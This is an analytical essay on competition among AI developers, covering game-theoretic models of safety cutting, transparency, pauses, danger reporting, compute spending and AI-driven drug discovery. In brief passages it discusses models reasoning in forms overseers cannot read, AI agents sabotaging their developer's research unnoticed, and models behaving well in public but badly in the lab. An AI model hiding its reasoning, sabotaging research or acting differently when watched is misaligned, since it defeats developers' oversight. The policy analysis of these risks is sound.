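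Suppose two equally capable states take every precaution, and enmity is 0.9, so that each values the other's success at 0.1. Each expects a payoff of 0.55. If decisiveness is 1 and one state cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52% and its expected payoff falls to 0.52, so it has no reason to cut. If decisiveness is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 73% and its expected payoff to 0.68, so both states start cutting safety.

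The table shows the outcome when each state knows the other's capability. The figures follow from the paper's equations, with enmity still at 0.9. A lead of 1 equals the advantage a state gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster if the states are equal | Chance of disaster if one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

A state that knows it is far ahead can take nearly every precaution and still seldom lose to a reckless laggard. States that discover they are level cut precautions to get ahead of each other. Whether revealing capabilities is good or bad on average therefore depends on how dangerous the close races are. In the paper's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, making both capabilities public lowers the risk, compared with each state knowing only its own, when decisiveness is below about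 6 and raises it when decisiveness is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how knowing more about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing how few it had. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the space race by proving that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

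These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The two races involved the same countries at the same time, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a long-range missile, so treating one as a race with hidden capabilities and the other as a race with public ones is somewhat arbitrary. The missile case also shows how much America built rather than how carefully it built.

For AI, the model currently supports secrecy more than openness. The leading developers are only months apart and can forecast fairly well how much extra computing power will improve their models, which probably makes the race more decisive. However, a company can hide the capabilities only of models it hasn't released, since rivals can test the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can be dangerous because it makes progress seem more certain than it is. They wrote in 2023 that experts thought human-level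 AI was decades away. That estimate now looks far too cautious, but their warning holds for any field where developers overestimate what they will gain by cutting corners.

### How a rival builds its models

A developer that learns a rival's methods can see where it stands and can also catch up more easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term, because it spreads useful technology, but he worried about the period when very advanced AI is close. If everybody has the same methods, the leader has little time to spare, and it may lose the race if it takes any precaution that slows its work or reduces performance.

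A developer with a 12-month lead can use a safety method that takes six months and still be ahead. If publishing its research cuts the lead to three months, using the method would put it behind. Bostrom was much more favourable to sharing safety techniques and goals, which he thought plausibly beneficial in both the short and the long term. He also saw an advantage in a close race, because one group would be less likely to end up controlling the technology.

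Gan's argument that laboratories would slow down if they all published their discoveries at once can be reconciled with this, because Gan is describing what happens when developers expect to share their future discoveries as well as their past ones. A company that makes a one-time release of last year's methods gives up part of its lead, but it and its rivals can still profit from keeping next year's methods secret. They are then closer together and have as much reason to race as before. Only a lasting rule that everyone must publish removes the reward for getting ahead.

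### Whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms in that position.

Both firms improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The more advanced the leading technology, the greater the danger of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. They can keep earning money from what they have already built. Early in the race, the profits from a better product outweigh the danger, so each firm continues whatever the other does. Eventually, each would rather stop, provided its rival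 stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A firm that wants to stop can do so safely, because it knows that its rival will notice and will have nothing more to gain by continuing alone.

That puts a limit on the race but doesn't make it safe. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two competing firms can continue until about 3.5. Under the example's assumptions, the chance of a disaster before they stop is 44% without competition and 78% with it.

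If news travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind a rival that doesn't know it has stopped, and the danger continues in the meantime. When news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had expected a quick response. But the delay has to be very long. In the paper's main numerical example, disaster comes after 1 unit of time on average, and two sensible firms might never stop racing only if news takes more than 15 units. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing only about 1.2, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes it worth stopping.

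Distrust is harder to overcome. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. The table uses their numbers and assumes only an 8% chance that the rival is sensible. It shows what a firm can expect from four plans, depending on how long news of a stop takes to arrive.

| Average delay | Stop now, at the same time as a sensible rival | Continue until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Never stop |
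|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Shortening the delay, which increases transparency, first makes the outcome worse and then better. When the delay is long, two sensible firms can agree on a date and both stop, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped takes too long and is too dangerous. When the delay is cut to 1, waiting for proof becomes tempting, so both firms wait, neither stops, and disaster is certain. At 0.5, stopping first is slightly better than never stopping, so endless racing is no longer inevitable, although it remains quite possible at this level of trust.

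With these numbers, that happens only when the rival has between about a 7% and 12% chance of being sensible. Rival companies probably trust each other more than that, though rival governments may not. The exact percentages matter less than the mechanism, because the range would be higher if stopping together were worth less relative to racing. A partial inspection scheme could give each side a reason to wait for the other's inspectors to report.

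The assumption that a firm can't restart is a more serious limitation. A company can resume training whenever it likes, and Fudenberg and Koh accept that their limit on the race doesn't hold in that case. A threat to resume could keep the race going longer, but it could also help enforce an early stop.

### What dangers a rival has found

A developer that warns the public about a dangerous ability in its own model also reveals that it has built a model with that ability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a laboratory that has evidence of a danger and can publish it or stay silent. Publishing helps defenders, such as software companies that can fix the flaws an AI has found. It also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced laboratories find dangers more often. A rival that fears falling behind may then speed up, which hurts an advanced laboratory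 most because it has a lead to lose.

In the paper's example, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. Speeding up is expensive, and it is riskier now that the danger has proved real, so the rival gains by doing so only if it is at least 60% sure that the laboratory is advanced. If every laboratory had to publish, the rival would be 70% sure and would always speed up.

When warnings are voluntary, only 18% of advanced laboratories publish them, compared with 28% of the others. This lowers the rival's confidence after a warning to exactly 60%, where it has no preference between speeding up and not. It speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it did so more often, more advanced laboratories would stay silent, and a warning would no longer be worth reacting to.

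Ding then adds a confidential channel through which a laboratory can warn defenders without its rival finding out. A public warning reaches more defenders, which makes it worth 0.25 more to the laboratory. But an advanced laboratory loses 3 if its rival speeds up in response, so it will publish only if the chance of that is no more than 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 8%. If the chance were higher, every advanced laboratory would use the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that weren't worth chasing, and the rival would stop responding to them. The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning therefore settles at about 8%. The rival still estimates a 60% chance that a laboratory issuing a public warning is advanced, so somebody who studied only the published warnings would miss the improvement.

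The table compares the results. The rows for compulsory reporting are based on the same assumptions, plus the assumption that laboratories would look for dangers just as hard if they had to report them.

| How laboratories report dangers | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily, in public only | 61% | −0.02 |
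| Voluntarily, in public or in confidence | 8% | −0.16 |
| Always, in public | 100% | +0.20 |
| Always, in confidence | No public warnings | −0.40 |

In the example, the average risk of an accident is 3.6% before any reporting, so none of these changes is dramatic. Still, compulsory publication is the worst arrangement and compulsory confidential reporting is the best, at least if the secret doesn't leak. California's mostly confidential incident reports come fairly close to the best arrangement.

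Rewarding laboratories for their warnings can also backfire. Without an outside reward, a laboratory in the model publishes only if the protection is worth more to it than the trouble and the competitive damage, so voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely. Publicity, prizes or subsidies can persuade it to publish even when the protection doesn't outweigh those drawbacks. In the example, raising the value of a warning to the laboratory from 4 to 7 leads more laboratories to publish, but the rival then always speeds up. The warnings now raise the risk of an accident by 0.08 points compared with no warnings at all, whereas at the lower value they reduced it by 0.02.

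Ding assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the leader were too far ahead, learning of its progress would discourage the rival instead.

### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

Anthropic warned on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders start fixing the flaws, and it also showed every other developer that Anthropic had a model good enough to find them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview, and his company soon expanded its own programme for giving security specialists access to its models.

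This fits the idea that a safety warning also works as an advertisement, but Ding, who describes both reactions, doesn't treat them as proof that the warning sped up the race. OpenAI had been running its programme since February, and letting defenders use a model is different from hurrying to build the next one. Anthropic also published test scores with its warning, so its rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the danger it described. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done that spring if Anthropic had said nothing.

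OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, is a better example of a quick reaction. The company reported that it launched a special effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours were evidently enough to change what some of its researchers were doing. But they were about mathematics and included no warning of danger, and working on a mathematical problem may do little to bring riskier AI closer.

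Confidential reporting worked well in the Mythos case because Anthropic sent the details of unfixed flaws to the people who could fix them, and rivals did not need those details. It would work badly for a danger that arises in training, because other developers most need that warning.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds a practical objection to keeping such evidence private. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and often talks to researchers at AI companies, reports that they learn about their competitors' safety practices mainly from published papers and risk reports, because sharing detailed information with a rival in private is legally and socially awkward. People have tried to set up private exchanges between laboratories and found it very difficult. The published documents usually lack the detail another company would need to copy a precaution, so she thinks developers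 should publish far more evidence about risk.

Cotra's proposal and Ding's model apply to somewhat different information. Instructions for monitoring an AI agent help a rival be careful without necessarily revealing how advanced the developer's own models are. A report that a model can break into banks reveals a good deal about the model's abilities but does little to help a rival make its models safer. A developer could publish the monitoring instructions in full and send the report to the people who protect banks.

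### Making all research public

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes much more radical openness in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which is part of an imagined agreement between the United States and China to limit the speed of AI development. Under "total research transparency", nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would be open to the public immediately. Anybody could buy computing time in companies' research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

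Weights and some training data would stay inside the data centres, where nobody could view them directly. To make theft harder, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and a copy of everything sent would go into a public database. At that speed, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days even if the thief had the whole connection.

According to the plan, a company has little reason to look for better algorithms if its competitors get them at the same moment. For example, people can check models for bad intentions by reading the reasoning that models write out in words, but a company might build a more capable model by letting it reason in a form that nobody can read. At present, each company has a reason to try this in case another does it first. Under total transparency, it would see any rival's attempt and could copy the results, so it could safely leave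 the idea alone.

The plan would also make outside scrutiny much easier. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes preparing a METR report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance how each question to the companies related to that risk, which ruled out open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". For months, only a few METR staff could discuss all the answers, because the companies had not finished deciding what to remove. A friend of Cotra's, quoted in a footnote, compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors.

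Cotra also admits that it would take away most of the value of companies' secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. She expects the world to settle for something weaker, based on outside evaluators.

Another cost is that secret projects outside the agreement could use the published research. By the plan's very rough estimate, 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them under total transparency. The figure would be 47% if inspectors and researchers worked inside a guarded area and published edited reports, and 14% if nobody could leave or send messages out. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. It hopes to reduce the problem by limiting how many new algorithms anyone develops.

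Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect both their weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, in his view, China could steal a system in the middle of rapid self-improvement, and the American companies would then have to keep going even if they saw the process going wrong.

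Total transparency makes sense as part of an agreement that also limits how fast developers can go. Each side would see at once if the other had stopped or cheated, which is the kind of information that helps most in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Without the limits, transparency would show close rivals exactly how close they were and give each of them the other's methods, which is what Bostrom feared. Adopting it in only one country would be riskier still, because foreign developers could read everything its developers did without revealing their own work. Even with an agreement, companies could compete over computing power and whatever training data remained private.

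*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a smaller measure, which would require any laboratory using a new model internally to let researchers at other laboratories use it too. Nobody could then gain an advantage by building a better research assistant. Governments would only have to check that the access was real and not absurdly expensive, which is much simpler than monitoring every experiment. According to the essay, however, the rule would probably speed up AI as a whole at first, by bringing weaker companies back into the race. Companies would also still have a strong commercial reason to build better coding models, because customers pay for them.

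### Releasing a model before it builds its successor

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the public to have access as well. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) starts from Amodei's proposal that a company should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available throughout the wait, which would last at least 90 days.

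He argues that if a company doesn't trust a model enough to release it to the public, it should trust it even less to design the next one. He also expects companies to release less as AI research speeds up, because preparing a product takes staff away from research and each new model that threatens jobs could provoke the government.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, has given some evidence that an unreleased model is valuable in the race. He wrote in September 2026 that the company's model Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying the model had made his team so productive that it would ship some products planned for the middle of 2027 at a company event in 2026. This is one manager's boast about his own company's model, but it is an unusually direct statement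 that secrecy helps a developer move faster.

Patel's main argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can be unsafe for the public but reasonably safe inside a company. Criminals might trick an obedient model into helping them attack a power station, whereas trusted researchers would not try. Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a criminal using its model, the company certainly can't rely on them to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging its research. That is a good point about monitoring, but a company might keep a model private because it fears what people would do with it, without having any particular reason to think the model would act against its developers.

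Conversely, a model could behave well in public and badly in the laboratory. Ordinary users don't give a chatbot access to the code that trains its successor, so 90 days of public use without incident would be weak evidence of what it would do with that access. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, generally supports the proposal but shares this doubt.

The rule's effect on the race depends on details that Patel leaves open. He would allow the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work. Domestic rivals couldn't use it for that either, so even after the 90 days its developer would have a better research assistant than they had. If the public version did help with research, the developer's advantage would shrink, but every developer in the world could benefit, including those not bound by the rule. In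 either case, rivals could also distill the public version.

Much of the slowing would come from the wait itself, which Amodei had already proposed. If a company produced a new generation every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, 90 extra days each time would stretch four generations from two years to three. Making the model public would also give outsiders a chance to find its faults and governments a chance to see what was coming. But it would show every competitor how far ahead the developer was, which is reassuring if the lead is long and dangerous if it is only a few weeks.

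## Where the money, computing power and products go

Critics say that developers promise cures and then build whatever keeps them level with their rivals. Parts of that claim can be checked against company accounts, usage studies and drug trials. The evidence so far suggests that developers use more computing power for research than for anything else, and that most of that research is aimed at improving AI.

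### How developers divide their computing power

Developers use computing power to do research, which includes training new models, and to run finished models for customers. The table gives rough figures for the two companies about which most is known.

| Company and period | Total spent on computing | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion | About $1.8 billion |
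| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most of it | Less than a third |

The figures in the last row come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The other rows are less certain. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's 2025 split from press reports, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the source for OpenAI's even split, also relies on reported figures.

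OpenAI's accounts suggest it may lean further towards research than that. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 included $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft. If all of that paid for computing power, research and development would account for 65% of OpenAI's computing bill that year.

The share of computing power used to serve customers rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, even though Anthropic's sales grew about 14-fold in a year. OpenAI has around a billion users, most of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

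AI developers spend only a small share of their research computing budgets on the final training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release.

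This helps explain why developers guard their methods. A rival that learns which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it properly. Secrecy probably also leads several developers to run the same failed experiments, on chips they could have used for something else.

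AI now does a good deal of this research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in November that its agents, working unaided in October, had completed about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

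These figures fit Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's business plan, in which AI improves AI and everything else follows from that. They don't support the view that the company uses most of its computing power for entertainment, but they also don't show that much of it goes to medicine, because no frontier developer publishes a breakdown by subject.

Outsiders can't fill that gap. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that it has no clear rule for separating frontier AI from uses such as video generation, and that it doesn't know how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary business. Its estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 therefore ranges from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so even a full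 breakdown of their work would leave out most of it.

### Who pays

Anthropic earns most of its money from large business customers. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together provided 74% of revenue. Usage charges brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 21%. Anthropic has a life sciences laboratory and a test version of a product for scientists, but it does not report revenue from science separately.

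Recent figures give some support to the developers' argument that ordinary products pay for research. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than it spent on computing. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that it earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Its sales were therefore about twice the cost of all its computing, including computing for research. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, partly because Anthropic had to rent expensive capacity at short notice.

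Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count. But it has signed contracts for about $895 billion of computing capacity and equipment, some of which run until 2045, and $70 billion of that falls due within a year. Those contracts limit how much it can safely give to projects that earn nothing. Because of them, if demand for coding agents fell short of expectations, Anthropic would have to find other paying customers quickly, more likely hospital systems than charities looking for a malaria drug.

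*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's promise to "bring forth an age of miracles". It also reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. These customers have far more influence over what Anthropic builds next than patients do.

OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development, more than its revenue, so investors were paying for much of its research. They may be willing to wait for a cure for a disease, but they also want evidence that the company can earn income from a billion users.

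### Chatbots, advertising and video

People mostly use ChatGPT for everyday help. OpenAI found in 2025 that three quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. About 4% of messages concerned programming, about 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. OpenAI reported that by 2026 multimedia, which includes analysing and making pictures, made up 7.8% of messages and was the fastest-growing use. The growth followed the release of a new image generator in April.

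Claude's users do more technical work. The Decoder reports that programming accounted for 35% of a sample of a million conversations from February 2026. PPC Land reports that personal use of the Claude app had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months, partly because advertising had brought in more casual users. The latest figure for science is from September 2025, when Anthropic reported that scientific tasks made up 7.2% of use, up from 6.3% earlier that year.

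A share of messages is a poor measure of value, since one good suggestion about an experiment could matter more than thousands of requests for recipes. The studies also miss many of the people most likely to do research. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic counts conversations in its own app and requests sent directly to it, but nearly half of its revenue passes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A drug company that uses Claude through Amazon would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

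The latest edition of Anthropic's study on this subject, from June 2026, comes with a survey that asks people what they would want from AI in an ideal world. Anthropic has so far released only initial findings, but a regular survey could eventually let researchers compare what people want with what companies build.

Serving free users is expensive, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and its cheapest paid plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl commercial promising that Claude would not carry ads. Competition led Anthropic to present itself as an alternative, much as defenders of competition would predict. But Anthropic can forgo advertising revenue because most of its revenue comes from businesses. A company that depends on advertising earns more when people spend longer in its app, which gives it a reason to build features that hold their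 attention.

Companion and video products are the clearest cases of developers competing for users' attention. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including one that flirts with users. That September Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched a similar product, Sora, five days later. Five days is too short to build such a product, so OpenAI wasn't simply reacting to Meta's launch, but both companies were evidently seeking the same attention.

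In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. Press reports said the company wanted the chips and staff for coding tools and business products, where Anthropic was doing well. If so, competition helped end the product that critics most often cite as a waste of computing power, but it moved the effort to programming rather than medicine.

### Proofs and an enzyme

General models have produced their most impressive scientific results in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, which had been open since 1859.

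Both proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Developers had been competing fiercely to build models that write code, so that competition probably helped mathematics directly, even though customers were buying coding agents for other purposes. A race to build commercial products can therefore produce some useful research in other fields.

The Lean community also checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis quickly, certifying it the day after its release. Biology has no equivalent check, because a computer can't confirm that a molecule will help a patient.

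In September 2026 Anthropic announced its best-known result in biology. About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR. The result is still unfinished because laboratory scientists have to find out what the enzyme system does.

The search used 210 million tokens, which would cost $10,500 at the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for text written by its Fable 5.1 model. The company spent that much on computing every eight or nine seconds that autumn. The figure leaves out staff, laboratory work and any earlier failed searches. Still, the example shows why a developer could do valuable science with a tiny fraction of its chips, and why the split between research and customers is a poor measure of how seriously a company takes disease.

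Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. The team had shared that work with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

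Both sides could be right, since two groups searching the same databases can find the same thing. But if the Copenhagen team already had the result, Claude sped up this discovery by months at most. The dispute may also do some harm whoever is right, because scientists who come to see an AI company as a competitor will be more careful about what they type into its chatbot, which will make the company's tools less useful to them.

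### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best test of an AI-designed drug so far is a trial of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used one AI system to choose a protein to target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. It chose the molecule about 18 months after choosing the protein, a process that commonly takes several years.

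*Nature Medicine* published the results of the phase 2a trial in June 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The researchers measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out, which normally declines as the disease advances. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 patients on the placebo.

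That is encouraging, but the uncertainty is large. The plausible ranges for the average overlap, at 11 to 186 millilitres in the first group and −116 to 76 in the second. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. About 83% of patients on the highest dose had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo, and liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. A larger and longer trial is needed to confirm that the drug works.

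No drug designed by generative AI appears to have won approval yet. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further than rentosertib. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large comparisons that regulators usually require. Its status as an AI drug is debatable because its inventors relied mainly on software that simulates the physics of molecules, supplemented by machine learning.

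Hassabis had expected the first drugs from Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind offshoot, to enter trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026. Even if the company meets the new date, it will take several years to learn whether the drugs help patients.

AI seems to have improved some parts of drug development more than others. Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety in small groups. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 molecules succeeded, about the usual rate.

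The numbers are small, but there is a good reason to expect that pattern. Software can design a molecule that dissolves well, reaches the right protein and leaves others alone, which makes it less likely to be toxic. A drug usually fails in phase 2 because blocking that protein does little for the disease, and nobody can tell from the protein's shape whether blocking it will help.

Trials also take time, and designing a better drug can shorten them only partly. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If 400 patients are enough to detect a certain benefit, 100 are enough for a drug that works twice as well. Recruiting 100 people is much quicker than recruiting 400, which fits Amodei's argument about effective drugs. But phase 3 trials in pulmonary fibrosis typically follow each patient for a year because the disease progresses slowly, and a drug that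 people will take for decades must be monitored for side effects for a long time, however well designed it is. Companies also have to make the drug reliably in bulk.

General AI could help with some of this work by finding suitable patients, drafting documents for regulators or predicting which proteins matter. Predicting the proteins would make the biggest difference, since it would stop companies from spending years testing molecules that hit the wrong target.

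### Money pledged to disease research

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, but gave no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money between the two.

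In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research and several other programmes. That is a large sum for a charity, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, or roughly $1 billion a week. Neither the pledge nor the forecast shows how much money has reached scientists who study disease. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI doing well in the race, because it consists mainly of the company's shares.

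Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for matching donations, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. None of that money is reserved for medicine, but gifts from people made rich by AI could fund more disease research than the companies do. That would be an indirect benefit of competition that wouldn't show up in a breakdown of computing power.

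### Whether general models have done more for medicine than AlphaFold

On the record so far, specialised tools have done more. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind finished in 2020, typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method was off by nearly three. DeepMind published the method and code in 2021, and the following year released predicted structures, now used by biologists worldwide, for some 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

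It also took little computing power by today's standards. DeepMind trained the final version in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips, though the experiments beforehand must have taken far more. Epoch AI estimates that the lab was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

DeepMind had less commercial pressure then, but AlphaFold came out of a competition. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest give research teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The teams predict the shapes, independent judges score the predictions, and the teams then explain their methods to one another. DeepMind won in 2018 and again, by a huge margin, in 2020. The contest rewarded a scientific result that people wanted and made it hard for teams to exaggerate their success. AlphaFold is therefore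 fairly good evidence that what AI laboratories compete over matters, but only weak evidence that they do better without rivals.

AlphaFold also had advantages that few medical problems offer. It could learn from decades of measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, and everyone agreed on what counted as a right answer. There is no similar archive of the causes of Alzheimer's disease. Amodei's "virtual biologist" might be more useful for problems like that.

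Drugs developed with general models would not have had time to show results in trials either. Rentosertib took a little over five years from the choice of its target protein to the first phase 2a results. A project that began with GPT-4 when it was released in March 2023 and moved at the same speed would reach that point in the middle of 2028. The lack of such drugs today is therefore weak evidence against the developers. The drugs now in late trials were mostly developed with tools that existed before ChatGPT.

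Drug companies don't disclose how much general models have sped up their work, and they have their own competitive reasons not to. A useful comparison would need the dates when similar projects chose a target, chose a molecule and started trials, and the tools each project used.

Developers can also become secretive about specialised tools once they can make money from them. In May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules. They withheld the code and let outside scientists use the model only through a restricted website. Scientists objected that they could not check or build on the work. DeepMind released the code six months later, but gave the weights only to academics who asked for them and barred commercial use.

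## Whether a developer can slow down while its rivals do not

Developers often defend both haste and secrecy by saying that if they don't build powerful AI, someone else will. They predict that rivals will carry on regardless, and conclude that a company that holds back will lose its place without making anyone safer. In 2026 some leading developers did slow down a little, once because the government made them, so there is now some evidence to check this argument against.

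### A promise, a forced hold and a letter

In January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, which carried no risk for them as long as nobody expected that to happen. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose its benefits. The first reason fits what he said in January, since China had not agreed to stop, but the loss of benefits would be a reason against a pause even if everyone stopped.

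The US government imposed the year's first real restraint in June. It made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Anthropic's best models were removed for twenty days. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, objected that the country was departing from a strategy of winning the race through innovation. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the hold was "hugely bearish" for investors.

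Anthropic survived the twenty-day hold comfortably. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as currently winning the AI race. But the hold was short, and the government restrained Anthropic's chief rival too. Customers did have alternatives, since two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. Use of Chinese open models was also surging, though Axios linked that to customers' efforts to save money. The hold restricted access to finished models, so it provides little evidence of what happens to a company that stops developing new ones.

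Employees of the leading companies took up that problem in July. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives of competing companies had signed. By mid-September, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

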